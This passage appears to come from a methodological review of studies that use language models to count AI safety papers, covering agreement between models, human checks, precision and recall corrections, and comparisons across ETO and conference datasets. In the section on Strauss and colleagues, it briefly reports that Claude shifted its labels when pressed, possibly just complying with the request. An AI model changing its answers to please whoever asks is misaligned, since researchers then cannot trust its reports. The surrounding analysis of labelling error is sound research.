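To test the labels, Silva and Oduro gave the same prompts to Gemma 4 26B A4B, a model from a different family. For the screen, they used 400 papers, 100 from each class. For the second stage, they used all 254 race-focused papers and 200 others. They weighted the results so that each sampled paper counted for the number of papers it represented.

| Decision | Agreement | Cohen's kappa (95% interval) | Gwet's AC1 |
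|---|---|---|---|
| Screen: keep or drop | 98% | 0.89 (0.81–0.94) | 0.97 |
| Screen: which of the four classes | 95% | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.95 |
| Gate: central enough or not | 85% | 0.46 (0.30–0.61) | 0.79 |

The gate's kappa is low partly because most papers pass, which puts chance agreement at about 72%. That figure also reveals a real difference between the models. DeepSeek passed 77% of papers, so Gemma must have passed about 91%:

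chance agreement = (0.77 × 0.91) + (0.23 × 0.09) ≈ 0.72

AC1 provides a check on this result. It calculates chance agreement as 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the average of the two pass rates. Here *q* is 0.84, so chance agreement is 0.27 and AC1 is about 0.79, which matches the published figure.

Gemma's pass rate was therefore about 14 percentage points higher than DeepSeek's, and the models disagreed on 15% of papers, so nearly all the disagreements must have been papers that Gemma passed and DeepSeek rejected. With Gemma's ratings, about 7,600 papers would have stayed in the study instead of 6,408. Silva and Oduro call the gate their weakest label. They report agreement on it only for ethics and safety papers together, so the reliability of the figure of 2,182 for safety alone is unknown.

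The choice of model made little difference at the screening stage, where Gemma would have kept 12.5% of all papers and DeepSeek kept 12.1%. Changing the definition seems to matter far more, since Silva and Oduro gave the safety label to only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because most papers in the conference corpus are obviously about neither safety nor ethics, so two models can easily agree on them. Roytburg and Miller's set contains only papers they had already judged relevant, and more of those are borderline.

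Silva and Oduro did not check their results by rewording a prompt while keeping the definition the same, or by running the same model twice. They set the models' temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into an answer, to 1.0. At that setting, a model may label a borderline paper differently each time. Some of the disagreement between DeepSeek and Gemma could therefore be randomness that would also appear between two runs of DeepSeek.

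### What a person found in the disagreements

One of the two authors then read the titles and abstracts of the 124 papers where the models had disagreed on a label that mattered to the findings. The author agreed with the study's own model on 96 of the 131 disputed labels (73%).

| Label | Disagreements | Author agreed with the study's model |
|---|---|---|
| Screen: keep or drop | 30 | 12 (40%) |
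| Gate: central enough or not | 34 | 29 (85%) |
| Whether the abstract mentions harm to people | 32 | 25 (78%) |
| Three labels about race | 35 | 30 (86%) |
| All | 131 | 96 (73%) |

The overall figure doesn't show how much the results differ between the two decisions that determine how many papers count as safety research. On the screen, the author preferred Gemma's answer in 18 of 30 cases. DeepSeek had kept all 18 of these papers, but the author would have dropped them. They included papers on bias in the statistical sense and on game theory with fairness as a motivating example. DeepSeek kept half of the 400 sampled papers, so at least 9% of the papers it kept were mistakes by the author's standard. Such mistakes are expected from a screen tuned for recall, and the gate may have removed many of these papers later.

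The author agreed with DeepSeek on the gate in 29 of 34 cases. DeepSeek was the stricter model, so this supports the lower total of 6,408. A second reviewer would strengthen the evidence, preferably someone who hadn't helped write the definitions. It is also unclear from the appendix whether the author could see the models' labels while deciding.

### Mistakes that both models make

The author reviewed only papers on which the models disagreed, so the 73% isn't an estimate of accuracy. If both models made the same mistake, nobody reviewed it. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this limitation, which could have a large effect.

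On the gate, the models agreed on 85% of papers, and the author sided with DeepSeek on about 85% of the disputed ones. If every label that the models agreed on was right, DeepSeek's accuracy was about 98%:

0.85 + (0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.98

If a tenth of the agreed labels were wrong, its accuracy was only about 89%. The review of disagreements would have given the same results whether or not those labels were wrong.

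The problem is greater for the screen, where the models agreed on 98% of papers. The screen rejected 60,916 papers. If 1% of these were safety or ethics papers that both models had missed, the study would lack about 600 of them. The sample of 200 rejected papers would contain only about two, and the author wouldn't have reviewed either because the models agreed. The finding that DeepSeek never wrongly dropped a disputed paper is therefore only weak evidence of high recall.

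The two models are likely to share some mistakes. They received the same prompt and abstracts, so an unclear rule could cause errors in both, and neither had access to details the abstracts left out. They may also have been trained on much of the same text. Similar results from the three-conference tracker would also provide little independent support for Silva and Oduro's labels, because the tracker used an earlier DeepSeek model and almost the same four classes.

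To find mistakes that the models share, someone has to label a random sample of papers, including ones the models agree on, without seeing the models' answers. Ideally, many of these would come from the rejected papers, where even a small error rate can mean that many relevant papers were missed.

### Comparing a model with people

Roytburg and Miller compared their language model's decisions on 120 papers, 40 from each of three conferences, with labels from two people. The two people agreed on 111 papers. The model's decisions matched one person's labels on 109 papers and the other's on 113, about as often as the two people agreed with each other.

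Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people. But the two agreed on 111 of 120 papers, which is also 0.925, so the figure is probably simple agreement, not corrected for chance. If about 60% of the sampled papers passed the filter, as the overall figures for those venues suggest, kappa would be roughly 0.84, which is still high.

The sample contained only papers that had already matched a keyword, so it provides no evidence about papers the keywords missed. The researchers also labeled the papers themselves. People who have written a prompt together have probably discussed many of the difficult cases, so they may agree more often than outsiders would. At CSET, where other researchers checked the labels of the staff who had built the classifier, agreement was only 75%.

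For *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a person labelled all 144 papers from the TrustNLP workshop on trustworthy language processing, and two language models labelled them independently, using their titles and abstracts. Agreement between the person and one of the models, Nova Lite 2.0, was 0.72 (kappa) for topics such as fairness, truthfulness, and machine ethics and safety. Having a person label every paper can reveal mistakes that the models share, because the person's label will differ from both. This is practical for 144 papers but not for 69,290, although a person could label a random sample.

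How often people agree with each other suggests how high a model's score could reasonably be. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people and a model classified 88 software engineering papers that involved AI, choosing from 22 categories for the problem each paper addressed. The two people chose the same category for 66% of papers, while the model's agreement with each of them ranged from 67% to 82%.

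The model's 67% agreement was close to the 66% between the two people, which suggests that the categories were hard to tell apart. Silva and Oduro can't make this comparison for their own categories, because only one person reviewed the labels. A kappa of 0.46 between two models could mean that one of them is bad at judging how central safety is to a paper, or that people would disagree about it just as much.

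### Sorting by title alone

A smaller study, the blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), bases its estimates on unchecked labels. It covers 59 publications from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind. A Gemini model received only the titles and gave each one a probability of being about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no and estimated how each company's share of safety publications had changed over time. Anthropic's estimated share fell, while OpenAI's rose.

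Titles are often too short to show how a paper should be classified. A title that names a new training method may not reveal whether the method is meant to make a model more capable or less deceptive. Company blog posts can be especially hard to classify because their titles are often written to attract readers.

Rounding can make the problem worse. If ten titles each have a 40% probability of being about safety, rounding counts none of them, although about four should qualify if the probabilities are accurate. At 60% each, rounding counts all ten instead of about six. A company that moved from clear titles to vague ones could seem to do less safety research even if its work stayed the same.

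The post reports no comparison with hand labels, and its confidence intervals don't account for mislabelled titles. Anthropic's 86 publications cover about five years, or roughly 17 a year, so changing three labels in an average year would move that year's share by about 17 percentage points. Hand labelling would have been better for a sample this small, since one person could have labelled all 378 titles in a day or so.

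The author thinks a more serious problem is that the publications aren't comparable. An entry in Google DeepMind's index of papers isn't equivalent to a post on the front page of a company's website. Anthropic's share might also have fallen only because the company started to publish more about its products, and better labels wouldn't resolve either problem.

### A broad set of "safety and reliability" papers

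In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities to find out whether researchers study the risks of AI products that people already use. They first narrowed the set by about half with a search for 23 terms, including "risk", "evaluation" and "testing". They then used an OpenAI model to check whether the remaining papers were about safety and reliability. The model rejected most of them, leaving 1,178, or 12.5% of the original set.

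The share is higher than in the conference studies partly because the definition is broader. It includes any work that identifies or reduces harm or makes models more reliable, and its testing category includes measuring what models can do. The corpus also differs because it combines papers whose title or abstract contains a term such as "language model" or "transformer" with research that Anthropic and OpenAI published on their own websites, all of which Strauss and colleagues counted as generative AI research.

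Strauss and colleagues report no test against hand labels, so the precision and recall of this set are unknown too. Their prompt could have encouraged the model to accept the label it was given, though the many rejections suggest that this wasn't a large problem. The paper variously names the model as o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, so anyone repeating the work would have to guess which to use. The model also had little more than a title for the 92 papers without an abstract.

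Strauss and colleagues' division of the papers into eight categories shows what can go wrong when each paper gets only one label. The category for risks after deployment explicitly included sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users) and persuasiveness, but the model put several papers on these subjects under alignment and other categories. This made research on deployed products look scarcer than it was. They noticed the problem and used keywords to count such papers separately. After dividing credit among the institutions involved, they found 6 from companies and 16 from universities. Their conclusion that companies publish little on these risks is probably still correct.

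In another check, the researchers asked two models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7, whether papers on testing dealt with AI systems before or after deployment. Both left many papers unclassified. When the researchers pressed Claude, it put most of these in the "before" group, a rare example of a follow-up request changing a model's labels. The result fits the researchers' argument that research on deployed systems is neglected, but without hand labels there is no way to tell whether Claude was right or just complying with the request.

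### Abstracts and full texts

Most of these studies rely on titles and abstracts because these are short, free and available for nearly every paper. But researchers choose what to emphasise in an abstract. They might not mention a whole section on how criminals could misuse a method, or they might promise safer AI when the paper only measures accuracy.

Models can also miss what an abstract implies. Silva and Oduro wanted to record every abstract that named Black communities, but their reviewer found that the model had missed phrases such as "dark-skinned patients". A similar problem could affect safety labels, for instance when an abstract describes an AI system that hides its intentions but doesn't use the word "deception".

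Hand labels don't solve this problem if the people who assign them also read only abstracts. A person and a model could agree and both be wrong about the paper's contents. Silva and Oduro plan to reclassify some papers from their full texts, which would give an idea of how often this happens.

In *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, Claude selected papers from less than their full text. It then read the selected papers in full to summarize and tag them, but this couldn't recover candidates it had already passed over. The author also switched to a cheaper version of Claude partway through, so the same model didn't process every paper.

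Full texts are also harder to obtain. The three-conference tracker used them to identify the organisations behind each safety paper, but couldn't retrieve 45 of the 999 safety papers from 2026 because their titles had changed before publication. A sensible compromise would be to use abstracts for most papers and full texts for those a model rates as uncertain or only marginally about safety.

### When safety is only the motivation

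Many papers mention safety to explain why their work matters. For example, an abstract might first say that language models could cause serious harm in hospitals, then introduce a way to train them with half the memory. Silva and Oduro's gate should rate safety as a side note and remove the paper. Roytburg and Miller's prompt should exclude it too, because safety isn't the main contribution. In the three-conference tracker, the paper would count if the model put it in the safety class, however low its centrality score.

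Papers that have another aim besides safety are harder to classify. For example, a paper might present a training method that makes a chatbot both more helpful and less likely to give dangerous advice. Silva and Oduro accept safety as one of several equal goals, so the paper could meet their criterion. Roytburg and Miller's prompt requires safety or ethics to be the main topic, so the same paper might be excluded. Much alignment training has both aims, so a small change in the wording of the criteria could change how many of these papers are classified as safety research.

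The opposite problem arises when researchers are motivated by safety but don't mention it. Riedel and Deibel meant the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* to include such papers if they probably wouldn't exist without concern about transformative AI.

A language model can't apply this test reliably from an abstract, because the answer depends on why the researchers did the work and what they would have done otherwise. Guessing from the authors' names and employers would favour organisations already known for AI safety, the same bias a commenter found in the bibliography.

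## How do labelling errors change a count?

A method can mislabel many papers and still report almost the right total, because each paper it wrongly includes makes up for one it misses. If the two kinds of error don't balance, a researcher who knows the method's precision and recall can correct the total:

true count = labelled count × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying the count by precision removes the wrongly included papers, and dividing by recall adds back the missed ones. The invented method marked 78 papers as safety, with 51% precision and 80% recall, so the formula gives 50, the number the careful reader had found.

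People who count papers in other fields use the same correction. In *Analysis of Global Pediatric Cancer Research and Publications*, Syrimi, Lewison and colleagues (2020) searched for childhood cancer research with lists of journals and title words. One of them marked samples of papers as relevant or not, which gave 82% precision and 75% recall. They therefore multiplied the number of papers by 1.09 when estimating global spending on this research.

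For the ETO classifier, the correction lowers the count instead. Its precision is 73.1%, so of every 1,000 articles it labels as safety, 731 are correct and 269 are wrong. Its recall is 79.8%, so those 731 are 79.8% of the true number, about 916. The classifier has missed 185 articles and wrongly included 269, so its total is only about 9% too high. Applying the correction to ETO's 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 gives about 41,000.

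The errors nearly cancel in the total, but they still affect statistics about the labelled articles. For example, ETO reports an average of 28 citations for safety articles and 16 for AI articles in general. If the wrongly included 27% were ordinary AI articles with 16 citations each, the correctly labelled ones would average about 32.

### Working backwards from ETO's scores

The figure of 41,000 is only right if the classifier is as precise on AI research in general as it was in ETO's test. The earlier reconstruction of that test gave a safety share of 31% and a false-positive rate of 13%, which follow from the published scores:

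1. For every 100 safety articles in the test, the classifier found 79.8 and missed 20.2.
2. Those 79.8 were 73.1% of everything it marked as safety, so it marked 109.2 articles in all, 29.4 of them wrongly.
3. The F1 for other articles equals 2*c* ÷ (2*c* + 20.2 + 29.4), where *c* is the number of articles it correctly rejected. For this to be 88.7%, as the macro-averaged F1 implies, *c* must be about 195.
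4. The test therefore had about 224 other articles (29.4 + 195) for every 100 safety articles. Safety articles were 100 ÷ 324, or 31%, of the test, and the false-positive rate was 29.4 ÷ 224, or 13%.

Rounding in the published scores could change either result by only a fraction of a percentage point.

ETO's own counts confirm that the false-positive rate must be below 13% for AI research in general. *The state of global AI research* reports about 1.2 million AI articles published between 2017 and 2022. At that rate, the classifier would have wrongly labelled more than 150,000 of them as safety research. But *The state of global AI safety research* gives only about 30,000 safety articles for those years, including the correctly labelled ones.

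A lower false-positive rate in the corpus than in the test would raise precision, but safety articles are also much rarer in the corpus, which lowers precision. For precision to remain at 73.1% when the classifier labels 2% of articles as safety, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.55%, one twenty-fourth of the rate in the test. The rate could be that low, but ETO reports no measurement of it.

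### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Doctors have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. If the disease is rare, the healthy people who test positive can outnumber the sick people who do. Statisticians often correct for this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper, although *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) also credits a discussion of it from 1970.

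Applied to papers, the estimator starts from the two groups that a classifier labels as safety:

labelled share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the invented example, the labelled share is 7.8%, the false-positive rate 4% and recall 80%, so the true share is (7.8 − 4) ÷ (80 − 4) = 5%. The simpler correction gives the same result, as it always does when all the figures come from the same papers. But the Rogan–Gladen version has the advantage of not using precision, which changes whenever safety papers become rarer or more common.

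The share of AI articles that the ETO classifier labels as safety research has risen from about 2%, in data up to 2023, to about 3% after ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the range to 2019–2024. The 3% is an estimate from two of ETO's counts in the new data. The 11,829 safety articles with American authors are 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. The 459,932 AI articles with Chinese authors are 25% of all AI articles, which implies a total of about 1.8 million. Some of the increase may come from changes to the corpus, since ETO also updated its data sources.

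The table uses ETO's recall of 79.8% and shows what the true share would be at different false-positive rates:

| False-positive rate | True share if 2% are labelled | Precision if 2% are labelled | True share if 3% are labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 100% | 3.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 75% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 51% | 2.5% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% | 25% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |

If a classifier labels 2% of AI articles as safety research, the true share depends on how many it labels wrongly and how many it misses. If it finds 80% of safety articles and wrongly labels 0.5% of the others, the true share is 1.9%. If it wrongly labels 1.5% of the others, the true share is only 0.6%. Recall, the percentage of safety articles it finds, matters less: at a false-positive rate of 1%, lowering recall from 80% to 60% would raise the estimate only from 1.3% to 1.7%.

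The formula can also give an impossible negative estimate, which happens whenever the labelled share is lower than the false-positive rate (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). With the 13% rate from ETO's test and a labelled share of 2%, the estimated share of AI research that is about safety would be about −17%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to labels from the language model GPT-5.4, which classified pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The paper set the corrected estimate to zero for any group in which the model labelled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. The method assumes the same error rates for all 65,704 pairs in the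 full set, as the paper acknowledges. ETO's test shows how badly that assumption can fail if the test items are harder than the rest.

A test of this size would also be much too small for a rare subject like AI safety. With three errors among 94 pairs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. That uncertainty matters less if a third of the pairs are similar, but the range is wider than the share of AI research that ETO labels as safety.

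*Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), on estimating how many people have coronavirus antibodies, separates the uncertainty into three parts, which come from the sample used to measure the test's recall, the sample used to measure its false-positive rate, and the main survey. A classifier that labels every paper in a corpus has no sampling error of the third kind. Measuring the classifier's recall and false-positive rate more precisely would therefore make the corrected share more certain, but labelling another million papers wouldn't.

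Measuring a low false-positive rate directly takes a lot of reading. If the rate is about 1%, a researcher would have to read roughly 6,100 random non-safety papers to estimate it to within a quarter of a percentage point. Even then, and even if recall were known exactly, the corrected share could be anywhere from about 1.0% to 1.6%. Reading a random sample of the papers that the classifier has labelled as safety takes far less work. About 400 of these would be enough to estimate the classifier's precision in the corpus to within five percentage points, and the simpler correction would then work if the researcher also had a good estimate of recall.

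### Errors that change over time

Constant errors can distort a growth rate as well as a total. If a classifier always misses 20% of safety papers, the number it labels correctly still grows at the true rate. But a constant false-positive rate adds a similar share of non-safety papers to the count every year, which makes growth from a small base look slower.

Silva and Oduro found that the share of papers about AI safety rose 13-fold, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. If their method wrongly labelled 0.25% of non-safety papers as safety papers in both years, the true share would have grown about 25-fold.

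The same figures limit how much of the growth a constant error rate could explain. Even if all 34 safety papers from 2020 were mistakes, the false-positive rate that year would be only about 0.5%. At that rate, fewer than 100 of the 1,282 safety papers from 2025 would be mistakes. For errors to explain the whole rise, the false-positive rate would have to reach about 6% by 2025, which seems unlikely.

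Changes in error rates are harder to rule out, and changes in vocabulary can easily cause them. In the first invented case below, ordinary papers start to use words that were once typical of safety papers. In the second, safety researchers adopt new terms that the classifier doesn't recognise.

| What changes from 2020 to 2025 | True share | Recall | False-positive rate | Labelled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
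| Ordinary papers use safety terms | 2% to 2% | 80% to 80% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 2.1% to 3.1% |
| Safety papers use new terms | 2% to 4% | 80% to 45% | 0.5% to 0.5% | 2.1% to 2.3% |

In the first case, the labelled share grows by almost half, although the true share stays the same. In the second, the true share doubles but the labelled share barely changes.

Both changes could affect the ETO classifier. ETO apparently introduced it in May 2023, and the change log mentions no retraining since. ETO reports that research on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. The classifier may miss newer safety work on these models, or accept ordinary articles about them because the text mentions alignment or harmful outputs. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without hand labels from each year.

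A change in the mix of topics can also change a classifier's overall recall, even if its recall on each topic stays the same. Silva and Oduro found that interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. If a classifier found 90% of the papers on interpretability and related work and 70% of all other safety papers, its overall recall would drop from about 81% to 77%. This drop is small, but a larger gap in recall between topics would make it larger.

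Silva and Oduro's comparison of screened and confirmed papers wouldn't reveal a mistake that both stages made more often in later years. Their comparison with a second model can't show whether this happened either, because it combined all six years. Of the 100 screened safety papers in that sample, only about five would have been from 2020.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, explain why high accuracy doesn't solve this problem. They studied what happens when social scientists treat a model's labels as correct and then relate them to another variable, such as an author's party. In one simulation, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Uncorrected labels are safe only if their errors average out at every value of that variable, which Egami and colleagues consider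 rare in practice. For a trend in AI safety research, the variable is the year of publication, so the errors would have to average out within each year.

### Reading a random sample

The most direct remedy is for people to read a random sample of papers from the corpus. If they read 1,000 random AI papers and 20 are about safety, the estimated share is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. This estimate doesn't require a classifier or depend on how well hand-picked test papers resemble the rest.

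The same sample can test a classifier, but it contains only 20 safety papers. If the classifier found 16 of them, its recall would be 80%, with an interval of about 58% to 92%. Narrowing that interval would require finding more safety papers, and most of the papers read in the search would be on other subjects.

The problem is worse for a single topic. Suppose a researcher wants 50 true examples of a topic that makes up 0.5% of a corpus:

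50 ÷ 0.005 = 10,000 papers

Because 10,000 is only the average, the researcher would have to plan to read about 12,400 abstracts for a 95% chance of finding at least 50. Reading even 10,000 abstracts at two minutes each would take more than eight weeks of full-time work.

A classifier could reduce the work. With 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate for the topic, about 29% of the papers it selected would be on the topic, so the researcher could expect to find 50 examples by reading about 175 of them. But the researcher couldn't use these examples to measure how many papers the classifier missed, because they would all be papers it had selected.

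Human mistakes matter more in a random sample too. If 2% of papers are about safety and a reader wrongly accepts 1% of the others, the estimated share will be nearly 3%. When two CSET researchers labelled the same article, they disagreed a quarter of the time, although many of those articles were presumably borderline. It would take fairly little work for a second person to read every paper that the first accepts, since there would be only a few dozen in a sample of 1,000.

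### Reading more of the borderline papers

A researcher can use reading time better by sampling more heavily where the classifier is likely to be right or unsure, then giving each paper a weight to undo the imbalance. The weight is one divided by the paper's chance of selection. In this invented example, people read 1,000 papers from a corpus of 100,000:

| Classifier's score | Papers in corpus | Papers read | Safety papers found | Weight of each | Estimated safety papers |
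|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 200 | 150 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Borderline | 8,000 | 400 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Low | 90,000 | 400 | 1 | 225 | 225 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **1,000** | **171** | | **2,125** |

Without the weights, safety papers would seem to make up 17% of the corpus instead of 2.1%. The sample also gives an estimate of recall. If the classifier labelled only the high-scoring papers as safety, it found 1,500 of the 2,125 safety papers, or about 71%.

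This estimate has a margin of error of about ±490 papers, compared with about ±890 for a simple random sample of the same size. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring papers. If the readers had found two safety papers there instead of one, the estimated total would have risen by 225. It would therefore make sense to read more low-scoring papers, even though few of them are safety papers.

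The weights work only if the researcher knows every paper's chance of being selected and no paper's chance is zero. ETO's hand-labelled articles came from several hand-picked sources, so they can't be weighted this way unless ETO knows how likely each article was to be chosen.

Silva and Oduro compared their two models on a sample of 400 papers whose design was suitable for estimating their screen's precision and recall. Each sampled paper from the safety class represented about 32 papers, and each from the two rejected classes represented about 300 on average. But a person labelled only the papers on which the models disagreed. Labelling all 400 would have given the study both estimates.

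Even a complete reading would have left recall uncertain. If none of the 200 rejected papers had been about safety or ethics, up to about 1.5% of all rejected papers, or roughly 900, could still have been. Lowering that limit to about 60 would have required reading 3,000 rejected papers without finding one about safety or ethics.

### Combining model labels with human ones

A hand-labelled sample can be unbiased but imprecise, while a classifier's labels cover everything but may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use both. For a share, the calculation is:

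estimated share = share labelled by the model in the whole corpus − (share labelled by the model in the sample − share labelled by people in the sample)

The part in brackets measures how much the model overcounts, and subtracting it removes the bias. For example, suppose a model labels 3% of a large corpus as safety. In a random sample of 1,000 papers, it labels 26 as safety, 13 of them correctly, and misses three others. People therefore find 16 safety papers, or 1.6%. The model overcounts by 1 percentage point in the sample (2.6% − 1.6%), so the combined estimate is 3% − 1% = 2%.

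The combined estimate is higher than the 1.6% from human labelling because the sample seems to have contained unusually few safety papers. The model labelled only 2.6% of the sample as safety papers, compared with 3% of the corpus.

The method makes no assumptions about how the model works or how good it is. But in its basic form, it requires the hand-labelled papers to be a random sample from the same corpus, so ETO's existing test set wouldn't be suitable. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the formula for an average is an old one from survey statistics, where it is called the difference estimator.

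When a subject is rare, adding a model's labels to the hand labels can do little to improve the estimate. In the example, the combined estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, the same as the hand labels alone. The model made 16 mistakes in a sample with only 16 safety papers, so its errors vary about as much as the hand labels do. With four mistakes, the margin would be about 0.4 points. With more than 16, the combined estimate would usually be less precise than the hand labels alone.

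*PPI++* (2023) fixes this weakness by adding a weight that sets how much the estimate relies on the model. A weight of 0 uses only the hand labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the example, the best weight is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 1.8% with a margin of about 0.6 points. So even a model that is wrong about half of the papers it labels as safety can make an estimate from 1,000 hand labels more precise.

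*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many hand labels such a study needs. It warns that researchers who treat a model's predictions as human labels will plan samples that are too small. With the error rates in the example, reducing the margin to 0.2 points would take about 9,100 hand labels with the model's help, or about 15,100 without it.

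Egami and colleagues extend this kind of correction to samples that include some papers more often than others, and to relationships such as trends. Their method, design-based supervised learning, gives every paper a number:

1. A statistical model predicts the probability that the paper is about safety, using the automatic label and other information, such as the year. It learns from the hand labels, but never from the label of the paper it is predicting.
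2. If nobody has read the paper, it keeps this prediction.
3. If someone has read it, the difference between the hand label and the prediction is divided by the paper's chance of selection and added to the prediction.

For instance, a borderline paper might have a predicted probability of 0.3 and a one in 20 chance of selection. If a reader judges it to be about safety, its number becomes 0.3 + 20 × (1 − 0.3) = 14.3. If not, it becomes 0.3 − 20 × 0.3 = −5.7. Neither value makes sense for a single paper, but the correction also accounts for similar papers that nobody read, and the errors cancel on average.

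The researcher can then compare these numbers across years to estimate a trend, with confidence intervals that allow for labelling errors. Egami and colleagues tried the method on 18 datasets and found little bias and accurate confidence intervals. To measure the growth of AI safety with it, people would have to read papers from every year, including some that the classifier had rejected. They would need to read a much larger fraction of the papers from early years than from recent ones, because the early years have few safety papers.

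## How much do the definition and the choice of venues change the total?

The definition and the choice of venues can make the total several times larger or smaller. At the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, AI safety made up 6.4% of papers in 2025 under their frontier definition. Counting AI ethics papers as safety too would raise the share to 12.4%. ETO's broad definition gives only about 3% across all English-language AI research, in data that end a year earlier.

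### The headline figures

| Study | Definition | Corpus, used as the denominator | Years | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, earlier data | Broad | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| ETO, newest data | Broad | English-language AI articles, about 1.8 million | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | About 3% |
| Three-conference tracker | Frontier | 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% (0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026) |
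| Silva and Oduro | Frontier | 69,290 main-track papers at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% (0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025) |
| Roytburg and Miller | Broad, but without fairness | 102,329 papers in the proceedings of 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |

Roytburg and Miller's figure leaves out their 609 mixed papers. Including them would raise it to 3.4%. The tracker's figure for 2026 covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS takes place at the end of the year.

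The newest ETO figure is calculated from the country counts in ETO's *Research Almanac*, last updated on 11 August 2026. ETO rounds its percentages, so the true result could be anywhere from 2.9% to 3.2%. ETO separately describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine as roughly 10% of AI research, which implies a total of about 2 million and supports the denominator.

The rise from 2% to 3% may not be entirely real. ETO also reported a 2% share for 2017–2022, with about 30,000 safety articles. But its separate overview, *The state of global AI research*, counted about 1.2 million AI articles in those years, which would make the share 2.5%. The older shares may therefore have been closer to 3% than reported.

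ETO's database also changed between editions. About 30% of the 45,000 safety articles from 2018–2023, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. For 2019–2024, ETO counts only 11,829 such articles. The later period replaces 2018 with 2024, when American researchers presumably published more on safety than in 2018, so the number should have gone up. ETO lists more accurate data on authors' affiliations among its recent improvements, which could explain the decrease. Comparing editions therefore isn't a safe way to measure growth.

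### Why the broadest definition seems to give the smallest share

ETO's definition, which includes robustness, explainability and most work on bias, gives a higher share of safety papers than the tracker's when both cover the same years. In the six years through 2024, the tracker counted 585 safety papers among 31,566, or 1.9%, compared with about 3% for ETO. ETO's overall share is lower than the tracker's in large part because three-quarters of the tracker's safety papers come from 2025 and 2026, which ETO's data don't include.

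Silva and Oduro's data can separate the causes further:

| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Frontier safety at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 3.1% |
| The same, but only up to 2024 | 1.8% |
| The same, with papers on fairness added | About 4.3% |
| ETO's broad definition, all English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | About 3% |

Dropping 2025 removes 1,282 of the 2,182 safety papers but only 29% of all papers, so the share falls by more than a third.

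The third row approximates ETO's definition. Silva and Oduro classed 3,013 papers from 2020–2024 as ethics, and fairness made up around 40% of ethics papers throughout. Adding these roughly 1,200 fairness papers to the 900 on frontier safety gives 4.3%. ETO's definition would exclude some of the fairness papers, such as arguments about what fairness means, but it would include many papers from the reliability class, which the calculation leaves out. Applying ETO's definition in full to these conferences would therefore probably give more than 4.3%.

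The last row is lower mainly because its denominator includes a lot of applied work. A hospital's study of software that reads scans and a utility's study of electricity demand can both count as AI articles, but few such studies are mainly about safety. In ETO's list of the companies with the most AI articles, State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, ranks above Baidu, Meta and Nvidia. The last row also uses a different labelling method and adds 2019, so the denominator may not account for the whole difference.

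### The same classifier on different groups of papers

The shares below divide ETO's counts of safety articles by its counts of all AI articles for 2019–2024, by country and company. They show how much the denominator matters when the definition and the classifier stay the same.

| Authors from | AI articles | Safety articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% |
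| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% |
| IBM | 2,673 | 241 | 9.0% |
| Amazon | 2,456 | 194 | 7.9% |
| Meta | 1,746 | 124 | 7.1% |
| Microsoft | 4,641 | 326 | 7.0% |
| Alibaba | 3,663 | 125 | 3.4% |

An article with authors in two countries counts once for each, and some articles lack data on where their authors work. Neither problem is likely to explain the gap between 1.2% and 9%.

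The large American companies in the table devote a much higher share of their papers to safety than the world average of 3%, and their researchers publish heavily at the leading machine learning conferences. This is further evidence that ETO's classifier would label a higher share of papers as safety work at those conferences than in AI research as a whole, although nobody seems to have published that test.

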